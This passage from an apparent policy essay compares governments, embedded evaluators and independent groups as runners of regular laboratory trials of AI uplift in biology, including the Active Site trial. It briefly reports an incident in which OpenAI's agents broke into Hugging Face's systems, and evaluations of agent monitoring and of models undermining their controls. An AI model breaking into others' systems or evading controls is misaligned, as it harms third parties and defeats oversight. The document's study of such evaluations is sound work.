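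More seriously, the centre stopped publishing its findings on AI systems. Members of Congress began asking why in August, and in November the Associated Press reported that publication was still suspended. The centre has continued to issue guidance, including ten voluntary practices for handling accidents during AI training and testing, which it published in October with the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But guidance cannot replace results, and when scheduled results don't appear, outsiders cannot tell whether the government is hiding bad news or has run out of staff.

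Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others hope the connection will bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and a better-funded trial would be worth little if the White House decided which results were published.

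Britain's changes have been gentler. In 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The minister responsible told Parliament that its work did not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias, and maintained that its priorities had always been the same. In 2026 another reorganisation moved it into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. These changes need not affect its work on biology, and being closer to the prime minister may help, but a five-year laboratory trial would have had to continue through both.

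Governments also have an interest in AI companies doing well. The minister who praised UK AISI's access to Mythos and Fable announced in the same answer that Britain was investing £500 million directly in British AI firms. CAISI is officially the industry's main point of contact in the US government. Their conflict of interest is weaker than a developer's, because neither government depends on the sale of one particular model, but officials may still hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses a leading company from their own country.

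American priorities could soon change again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in that month's elections and have promised to investigate AI companies. Democrats could press CAISI to resume publication. A law or a contract lasting several years would better protect a series of trials if it fixed the task, the schedule and the deadline for publishing results.

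Money is a more immediate limit in the United States. Paying 200 participants the $50,000 each that Righetti suggested would use up CAISI's entire annual allocation, leaving nothing to rent a laboratory. Even a much cheaper trial would take a large share of its budget, and the centre would need extra staff to supervise it.

### Separating the standard from the verdict

Under the executive order, the NSA's director oversees both the standard for a covered frontier model and its application to each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no outsider can catch a mistake. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold has a similar problem. Unlike Anthropic, the NSA has no product to protect, but it can still make mistakes, and secrecy makes them harder to find.

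The federation proposes using federally funded research and development centres, which do research for the government under long-term agreements that restrict their work for others. It names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The centres do not depend on developers for income, so they would gain nothing from a particular verdict. They would assess the models, and government agencies would keep the final decision, much as in the government's scheme for approving cloud computing services. The federation admits that another step would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts.

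The proposal is an improvement because it would put a second group of experts between the developers and the agencies that decide. But the centres would be more independent of the developers than of the government. All four work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and a centre may be reluctant to contradict an important customer. It would help if a centre published an unclassified summary of its methods and of any disagreement with the NSA.

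The federation wrote its proposal for hacking tests, and its candidate centres have experience in computing and security. Biology would need centres with suitable laboratories. Los Alamos is a federally funded research centre, and its pilot gives some idea of how the arrangement could work. The laboratory paid for the study from its own research programme, and its staff designed and ran the experiment. OpenAI supplied the model and some technical help. The study would be a credible continuing trial if it had 200 volunteers instead of ten and were repeated every six months.

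### An international body

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier has argued for an international body. It could run trials for countries without their own testing institute, and a change of government in Washington or London would not necessarily end the series. The main objection is that it would need both intelligence about attackers and access to models without safeguards, which governments and companies guard most closely. The United States classifies even its method of measuring hacking ability, so it is unlikely to share such material with an organisation that includes its rivals. An international body could more easily run trials of harmless tasks with models already on sale, since these require neither secret intelligence nor special access.

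## The case for third-party evaluators given access by developers

Like a government, a third-party evaluator has no model to sell, but its priorities don't change after an election the way a government's can. It can also run the same test on several developers' unreleased models if each of them agrees, which would save a lot of effort in a laboratory trial. Suppose five developers each want to compare 100 volunteers who use their model with 100 who have only the internet. Five separate trials would need 1,000 people, while one trial with a shared comparison group would need 600, and everyone would do the same task.

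*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case for outside scrutiny. It accepts that developers have good reasons to keep many safety details confidential, and that most outsiders would need an expert to interpret them anyway. It proposes that auditors see the private information and publish their conclusions, as they already do for investors with company accounts. Having private auditors would also make the public less dependent on governments for technical skill and speed. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably get some of this work, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

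Comparisons between developers also need a shared method, and evaluators mostly lack one. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, complains that figures are hard to compare across firms when each invents its own test. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence says she has to help every client define what a good result is. Much of their work concerns products that businesses build with AI, but the results of biology trials would also be hard to compare if each evaluator used a different task.

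### How an evaluator gets access

A developer usually invites an outside organisation to test a model. Once the two sides agree terms, the evaluator connects through an interface to a version of the model on the developer's servers, runs its tests and reports the results, often just before a launch. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most third-party evaluations have worked this way, sometimes with a model without safeguards. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it invites experts partly to check its safety claims and guard against blind spots.

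An evaluator working this way sees what the model produces, but not how the company uses or supervises it. Documents can fill part of that gap. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The reviewers had five passages left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

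In an embedded assessment, the evaluators work inside the company. They agree terms on access and secrecy, usually move into the developer's offices, and read internal documents, query models and interview staff. If something looks odd, they can ask the engineer responsible. They then write a report, which the developer checks for secrets before publication. Charnock and colleagues compare this with on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and food production. They argue that the arrangement also protects the developer, because it can show outsiders its most sensitive systems under its own physical security.

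A government can settle who counts as a qualified evaluator by designating or licensing organisations. An agency sets criteria, and an organisation applies by showing that it has the expertise, independence and methods to meet them. A developer then hires an approved organisation, either by choice or because a law requires it. The organisation could test through an interface or at the company's offices.

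Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that an independent verification organisation's findings should apply only to the version and use of a system that it checked. An updated model would need a new assessment, which would create regular demand for testing. However, these organisations check whether a system meets requirements that others have written, so they would run a laboratory trial only if those requirements called for one.

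### Two short assessments in 2026

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. A staff member spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about.

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluators spent six days on site studying the agents' behaviour, but they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. Because there was so much material, they also left a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

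In the Anthropic assessment, one person found new problems in three weeks, which is good evidence that outsiders can contribute. Neither assessment shows how much such a small team would miss. Both examined how a company controls its own AI systems, so they provide little evidence about how an evaluator would manage a trial with volunteers.

### What the companies promised and what they signed

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

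Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that its first partner for this work would be Accenture, a large consultancy, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

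Anthropic's evaluation deal with Accenture is not exclusive, and Accenture will also work with other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now, while METR planned to use its own funds.

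Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. The team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions.

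Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. The highest level, which METR has, adds employee-like access. SecureBio has much more experience of biology than METR but is at the lowest level. Anthropic would consider expanding SecureBio's access after the current review.

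OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the assessment, the assessors may receive saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The detailed terms are narrower than Altman's phrase suggested. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

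Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

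Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the pilots did not meet Altman's pledge. He is right, since an ordinary employee does not need permission to talk to most colleagues. But for a laboratory trial, access to staff messages would matter much less than having a model that stays the same for two months.

Evaluators and companies have also argued over who controls publication. To protect trade secrets, they have discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so an organisation can evidently still work for two rivals. But even a rule that applied only to individuals would make it harder for one team to test several companies'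 models in the same way, which would weaken the main argument for third-party evaluators.

### What the law requires and what it permits

A company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement, so several legislatures have tried to give outside evaluation a legal basis. Kalkar and colleagues summarise the American measures, and Charnock and colleagues quote the relevant parts of the Illinois law and the European code. In the table, "large developers" means the large companies that train the most advanced models.

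| Measure | What it requires | What it leaves optional |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | Large developers must hire a third party for an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 | Practical trials, unless the developer's own framework promises them |
| California SB 813 (September 2026) | Organisations that want to be independent verification organisations must obtain the state's designation by 2028 | Developers need not hire one |
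| California AB 1405 (companion to SB 813) | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | Registration does not oblige a developer to order an audit |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (May 2026) | The state runs a pilot programme for testing AI systems against its own risk standards | The state can select up to five organisations to do the testing |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories must ensure that qualified, independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations | Companies can decline to sign |
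| FRONTIER AI Act (US bill, July 2026) | Nothing yet. It would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department | Everything, unless Congress passes it |

Illinois has passed the strongest American law so far, but the auditor checks only whether a company has met the law's requirements. These include publishing a framework that describes how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A company whose framework contains no laboratory trial could probably pass the audit without running one.

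The European code comes closer to requiring capability trials because it calls for evaluations of the model itself. But a benchmark is a model evaluation, so this requirement alone does not guarantee that anyone will recruit volunteers for a trial.

The FRONTIER AI Act could do more for continuing trials than any law already passed. Its six-month cycle matches the schedule that Righetti proposed, and the government could make a practical trial part of the checks that licensed organisations must carry out. The bill's stated purpose is to verify that developers are mitigating catastrophic risks, which would be hard to judge for biology without knowing how much a model helps people in a laboratory. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

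Another federal proposal, a June discussion draft, would have made CAISI the main licensing body. Licensing would add a lot of work for an agency with so little money, and its decisions would be open to the same political pressure as its test results.

### Whether these arrangements would produce laboratory trials

The agreements signed so far mostly cover other risks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions about whether models try to undermine attempts to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

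| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (March) | Monitoring of internal AI agents | One person for three weeks |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI (July and August) | Agents' behaviour in one incident | Six days on site |
| Faculty at Anthropic (announced September) | Model tests, alignment and safeguards | At least $1 billion from each company over five years |
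| METR at Anthropic (announced October) | Risk assessment | Six people |
| SecureBio at Anthropic (announced October) | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Narrow review at the lowest access level |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (announced November) | Whether models undermine their own controls | Six people for four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI (announced November) | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
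| METR at OpenAI (announced November) | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run | Two assessments |
| Goodfire at OpenAI (announced November) | Analysis of models during training | Researchers working at OpenAI |

Only SecureBio's work is specifically about biology, and it consists of reviewing a chapter Anthropic wrote. None of these projects has robots as its stated subject. Faculty's remit could include a biology trial, but Anthropic has not announced one.

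The main proposal for expanding embedded assessments also does not give priority to such trials. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with the monitoring of a developer's internal agents, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of its models. Their choice is reasonable after the summer's incidents, and outsiders can hardly examine these matters without working inside the company. But an evaluator could study what a novice can do with a chatbot in a laboratory without visiting the developer's offices, because the people being studied are outside the company.

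Such an evaluator would still depend on the developer to keep one version of the model available throughout the trial. Apollo's four months might be enough for an eight-week experiment if somebody had already recruited the volunteers.

A trial would be harder to secure than an evaluation done in an office. A developer can vet six evaluators and give them company laptops, but a trial might give 100 strangers access to a model without safeguards. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A developer might therefore insist that participants use supervised computers in a single building, which would suit a laboratory trial anyway.

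Money is not the main obstacle for the largest evaluators. In six months, METR raised commitments of about $71 million. It could afford to pay 200 participants at Righetti's suggested rate, a total of $10 million, but it plans to spend its money on subjects such as autonomous capabilities, AI systems that improve themselves, and incidents involving AI agents.

Anthropic and Accenture could afford such trials even more easily. Two trials a year for five years would cost $100 million in payments to participants, or 5% of the $2 billion the two companies together expect to invest. So whether such trials happen depends mainly on what the evaluators and their hosts decide to study.

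Embedded evaluators could still make developers' own trials much more credible. For Mythos 5.1, they could read the catastrophic scenarios that Anthropic withheld and check whether the experts' ratings seemed fair. They could also find out whether the company had run other, unpublished trials, and whether the released model was noticeably better than the version participants used. If another organisation ran a trial, they could confirm that the developer had not changed the model during it. This would cost far less than a new experiment. SecureBio would be a natural choice if Anthropic gave it fuller access.

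### What evaluators ask for

Evaluators know that access on a developer's terms can compromise their work, and some have set minimum conditions. The best-known are in AEF-1, the standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard. An evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally examine its internal workings. It also needs enough computing power for repeated and exploratory tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

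These are sensible conditions for tests on computers, but a laboratory trial would need more specific ones. "Enough time" would have to mean months with an unchanged model. Control over the scope would have to include choosing the task, the number of volunteers and what the comparison group may use. The standard could also require the developer to disclose any change to the model or its safeguards during the trial.

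Other conditions concern honesty about the limits of the work. The day before Anthropic announced its agreement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about restrictions and redactions. OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research could publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its assessment, which Apollo considers essential. OpenAI also wants evaluation reports to specify which claim a test was designed to examine. Evaluators who followed that advice in a biology trial would have to say whether they had measured planning on paper or work at a bench.

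SecureBio has published principles for testing models while remaining independent of their developers, according to *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter. More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, wrote in a public letter on 18 September that financial independence requires, at a minimum, that developers not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on the findings.

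Charnock and colleagues go further, and want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months and a named senior employee to answer for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and to a government if the company's own arrangements failed. This would make a bad result harder to ignore, but the developer would still decide what to do in all but the most serious cases.

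Even generous access may not last. Adan and colleagues argue that evaluators are independent only if they can keep repeating their tests without risking their access. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, researchers who designed an evaluation but did not control its infrastructure had at most partial independence. METR has much more money than those projects had, but it similarly relies on developers whenever it needs an unreleased model. A company that dislikes a trial's result can decline to supply its next model.

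If a developer withdrew access, the evaluator could test only the public version, with its safeguards on, and the results would no longer be comparable with the earlier ones. It would be better for the developer to sign a contract covering several rounds before anyone has seen the first result. The contract would fix the kind of access for each new model and let the evaluator announce publicly if the developer withdrew. Under AEF-1 the evaluator would still choose the task, so the developer could not switch to an easier one after a bad round.

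## The case for independent research groups running regular trials

An independent research group has no model to sell and no government to protect from embarrassment, and it can set its own timetable. It also has good reason to publish, whereas companies and governments often have reasons not to. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, nine were already public and four were under review, but three will probably never be published because of security or commercial secrecy.

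The best evidence from an independent research group comes from Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which ran the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues reported. Luca Righetti helped run the trial and then proposed a regular series.

### A trial every six months

In his METR post, Righetti accepted that nobody could run a randomised trial for every new model. The series he proposed would therefore test several models in each round, about every six months at first and more often later. Benchmarks would cover the time between rounds, and the trials would show how far to trust the benchmark scores. If a model that scored 60% on a written test gave novices no help in the laboratory, a later model that scored 62% would be less alarming.

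Righetti's "continuous" version, in which new volunteers would start as each model came out, would shorten the wait for results and give a permanent team steady work. But every model would need its own volunteers, and he counted four launches of frontier models during Active Site's trial.

Righetti's plan carries some extra risk because the trial results come after release. He thinks a few months of this risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, but he acknowledges that the plan fails if the company cannot undo the release, the possible harm is too great, or the next trial is too far off.

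Results for a new model could be slow to arrive. Active Site finished its experiment in August 2025 and published in February 2026. At that pace, results for a model released just after one round began would take six months until the next round, two for the experiment and another six until publication, or 14 months in total. Publishing within a month would cut this to nine. Even then, the results would come too late for a model whose weights people have already downloaded, although a trial of the best closed models could still give warning of what downloadable ones may do later.

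### The Active Site trial

Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area, none of whom had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main laboratory techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. Active Site then randomly assigned 76 people to a group with the internet alone and 77 to a group that also had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off.

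The volunteers spent four hours a day, five days a week, in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. They received objectives and safety training but no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks imitated the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but they were separate exercises and used low-risk materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers registered their main measure, completion of all three, before the trial began, and the people who scored the work did not know who had used AI.

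Hong and colleagues give the overall result, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
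| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The main result depends on nine people. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data do not show that AI made no difference, because they are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. More of them also succeeded, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the volunteers who attended nearly every session, but excluding dropouts weakens the random comparison, and the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance of a lucky result. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, but this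 is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the same people went through the steps in sequence and an early lead carried forward.

Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI users succeeded at a typical task of this kind at 1.42 times the internet-only rate, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. They devised this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis. Still, the interval's upper limit makes it unlikely that the AI of mid-2025 tripled a novice's chance of success at such a task.

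Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the volunteers with AI lost some confidence that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Four in ten volunteers in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph. UK AISI found that heavier users of AI were more likely to succeed in the laboratory, but Hong and colleagues found no clear link between use and success in the cell-growing task, the only task with enough successes to check.

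### What forecasters had expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. The median forecast was that 12% of trial participants would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. The 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, were the most accurate, with medians of 8% and 16%, but they also expected AI to double the success rate. The groups were small, so their ranking is less certain than the finding that most people overestimated the models.

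The institute also asked about the chance of people causing a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a repeat in 2026 found success rates of 5% without AI and 25% with it, the median estimate would rise to 0.7%.

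In his 2024 essay, Righetti wanted people to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. These surveys do part of this by recording how a given result would change a forecast, but no company or government has said what it would do if 25% of novices succeeded.

### Why novices did better at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a far larger effect in work done on a computer. The team, mainly from SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology tasks, from multiple-choice questions to problems they had up to 13 hours to solve. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had taken four of the tests without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

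Both studies offered models from about the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot account for much of the gap. The kind of work probably explains most of it. A written question only requires the right answer, but a volunteer in a laboratory also has to carry out the advice and notice if it fails. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the risks and possible defences, advises against directly comparing uplift from written, computer and laboratory studies. It recommends measuring five things separately: finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. A regular laboratory trial could record all five for the same volunteers and show where AI stops helping.

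The computer study also has weaknesses. Ten people without science backgrounds did the written tests, alternating between AI and the internet in a fixed pattern rather than at random. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, and most did one long task each. Some participants had experience testing language models, which may have made them better than ordinary novices at using AI.

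The study's most useful finding for a continuing trial is that models working alone often beat novices using them. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices with AI scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test. One of the models available to them, o3, had scored 43.8% by itself. Novices could therefore improve a lot by learning when to trust the model, even if developers released nothing new.

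### Bad advice and missing skills

The volunteers' conversations with the models suggest that wrong advice contributed to the laboratory result, which is commonly explained by novices' lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually pick up by working beside someone experienced. SecureBio and RAND studied the transcripts, and *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models often gave wrong advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, told the Hindustan Times that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The AI group did worse only in the DNA task, which depended heavily on choosing the right materials, and the models often recommended the wrong ones.

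Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, according to the same analysis. This affects how long the trial's result stays valid, because a new model can remove an error as soon as it is released, while people's manual skills change slowly.

Between rounds, researchers could also use the transcripts as a cheap test, by putting the novices' questions to each new model and having specialists check the answers. This would avoid the usual weakness of benchmarks, that experts write the questions. It would still be imperfect, because a novice who got a better first answer would have asked different follow-up questions.

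In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that inexperience is a poor safeguard, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives their argument some support, since more than half of the volunteers without AI learned to keep human cells alive, a task the organisers had expected to depend on personal teaching. But fewer than one in five in either group completed each of the other two core tasks, so inexperience still stopped most people within eight weeks, though an attacker might have much longer.

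### How many volunteers each round needs

A continuing trial is useful only if it has enough volunteers to detect the changes that matter. Suppose 6.6% of people finish with the internet alone, as in Active Site's trial. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and call a result significant if chance alone would produce one so large less than 5% of the time. An approximate formula for the number of volunteers in each group is

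n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

where p is the success rate without AI, q is the rate with it, and 7.85 reflects the 80% and 5% standards. For a rise of 15 percentage points, p is 0.066 and q is 0.216, which gives about 80 people in each group.

| Success rate with AI | Rise | Volunteers in each group | Total for two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.6% | 15 points | About 80 | About 160 |
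| 16.6% | 10 points | About 160 | About 320 |
| 11.6% | 5 points | About 515 | About 1,030 |

Active Site used a less demanding test, checking only for improvement. On that test, detecting the 15-point rise takes about 65 people in each group, and detecting the 5-point rise takes about 405.

When Active Site planned its trial, pilot work suggested success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would have given a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder. Hong and colleagues later calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to roughly 12%.

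A trial of the same size every six months could probably detect a jump of 15 points, which the median forecaster had expected in 2025, but it would probably miss a slower rise. After seeing the results, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. If the rate without AI stays at 6.6%, a trial of Active Site's size would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the 2030 difference, even on the less demanding test. Officials could then receive several reports of "no significant uplift" while the risk slowly grew.

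Measuring a change between rounds is harder still, because two rounds involve four groups and luck affects the results of each. If AI gave no uplift in one round and 15 points in the next, researchers would need about 125 people in each of the four groups to detect the change reliably. For a change of 5 points, they would need about 900 per group. Giving one group an older model avoids much of this problem, because researchers can compare the old and new models directly, under the same conditions and with the same kind of volunteer.

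Larger trials would cost more, though it is hard to say how much. Active Site spent $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per volunteer. At that rate, a trial with 1,030 people would cost almost $13 million. Righetti says most of the cost is fixed, which would bring the figure down, but Active Site already ran morning and afternoon sessions to fit 153 people into its laboratory. A trial nearly seven times as large would need more rooms and supervisors.

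Choosing a better measure would save more money than cutting the budget. Suppose AI makes success 1.42 times as likely, in line with the trial's estimate for a typical task. To detect that improvement, researchers need about 1,500 people in each group if 6.6% succeed without AI, but about 80 if half do. A regular trial should therefore measure intermediate steps that about half of novices can complete, and the researchers should name those steps before they begin.

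Measuring how many intermediate steps people complete is good enough for tracking whether AI's help is growing, but someone who gets halfway has not made a virus. A government considering drastic restrictions would also want to know how many people finish. Active Site's trial recorded both, and later rounds should do the same.

### Testing several models at once

Righetti is right that adding a model is easy once the volunteers are in the laboratory, but doing so doesn't give researchers a separate result for that model. Active Site let its AI group use any model from the three companies and switch between them, so its result describes what people could do with all the leading models together. It can't show whether one company's model helped more than another's.

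A trial that measures the effect of several models separately needs a different group of volunteers for each one. On the figures above, a trial comparing four models with the internet alone would need about 400 volunteers in total to detect a 15-point rise for each model, and about 2,580 to detect a 5-point rise. If Active Site had divided its 77 AI users among four models, each model would have had about 19 users.

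Letting one trial group use several chatbots is realistic, since an attacker can do the same, and it suits the question of whether the public as a whole has become more dangerous. But the benchmarks Righetti wants to check score each model separately. One combined trial result every six months could show that novices are getting more help as scores rise, though it would take years to work out what a particular score means.

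As a compromise, a trial could keep the numbers manageable by letting one group use any current model, a second use a single older model, and a third use only the internet. With 80 people in each group, it would need 240 volunteers, about 90 more than Active Site had. It would show how much AI now helps and whether that help has grown, but not which company was responsible.

Ranking companies might also make those that expect to come out worst less willing to help the researchers. The leading developers supplied Active Site with models without safety classifiers, and staff at several companies helped design and run the trial. Without that help, the researchers could still buy ordinary access, but they would then be measuring the models together with their safeguards.

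It is also difficult to keep the models fixed. Active Site's volunteers received GPT-5 on day 28 of the 39-day trial and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. This was realistic, since an attacker would also switch to a better model, but it makes rounds harder to compare. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted developers to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study.

The task should stay similar too, but not identical, because once the researchers publish their methods, later volunteers may find the task discussed online and companies may train new models on the text. Several of the practitioners suggested that organisations build a shared library of tasks. Researchers could draw a new task of the same kind for each round, after a small pilot to check that it was about as difficult as the last one.

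### Results about old models

The obvious complaint about any such series is that its results are out of date when they appear. By the time Hong and colleagues published, companies had released newer models than any in the trial. Someone deciding whether to release a model next week can learn little from a laboratory experiment that ended six months ago.

However, many decisions take longer. Legislators spend months on a bill, and Righetti notes that reliable safeguards also take months to develop. A company that sees uplift rising from round to round can start building stronger filters before it needs them. A trial of last year's models also gives a minimum estimate of uplift from current ones, since a newer model from the same company will usually help at least as much. The complaint is stronger when the result is reassuring. Models from 2026 already give better advice, so the 2025 trial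 is not evidence that current ones are harmless.

Publishing faster would help more than testing more often. Active Site had to design its tasks, analysis and scoring from scratch. Later teams can reuse much of this work because the researchers have published their code. A team with a registered analysis plan could release the main figures within weeks and cover the transcripts in a later paper.

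### Novices or experts

Some critics think Active Site studied the wrong people. Someone with biology training who lacks one skill may benefit from AI long before a complete beginner does, because the trained person knows what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. If so, AI could be helping trained people well before a trial shows that it helps novices. People with scientific training have also been behind some of the best-known biological plots, including those of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

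There are still good reasons to study novices. They are far more numerous, so a small increase in what each can do may add many potential attackers. They are also easier to recruit and more alike, so a fair comparison needs fewer people. But a result for novices shouldn't be treated as a result for everybody. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* distinguishes lone attackers from organised groups, insiders and states. A lone attacker may get useful information but still fail at the practical work, while a group can pool its members' skills. A state team may gain relatively little from AI, but even a small gain could matter because it already has specialists and equipment. The results of Active Site's trial apply mainly to lone beginners.

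Righetti accepts that expert trials are important and wants researchers to start piloting them now, but he thinks they will be substantially harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, original research has no agreed pass mark, and the work needs more oversight the closer it comes to a real weapon.

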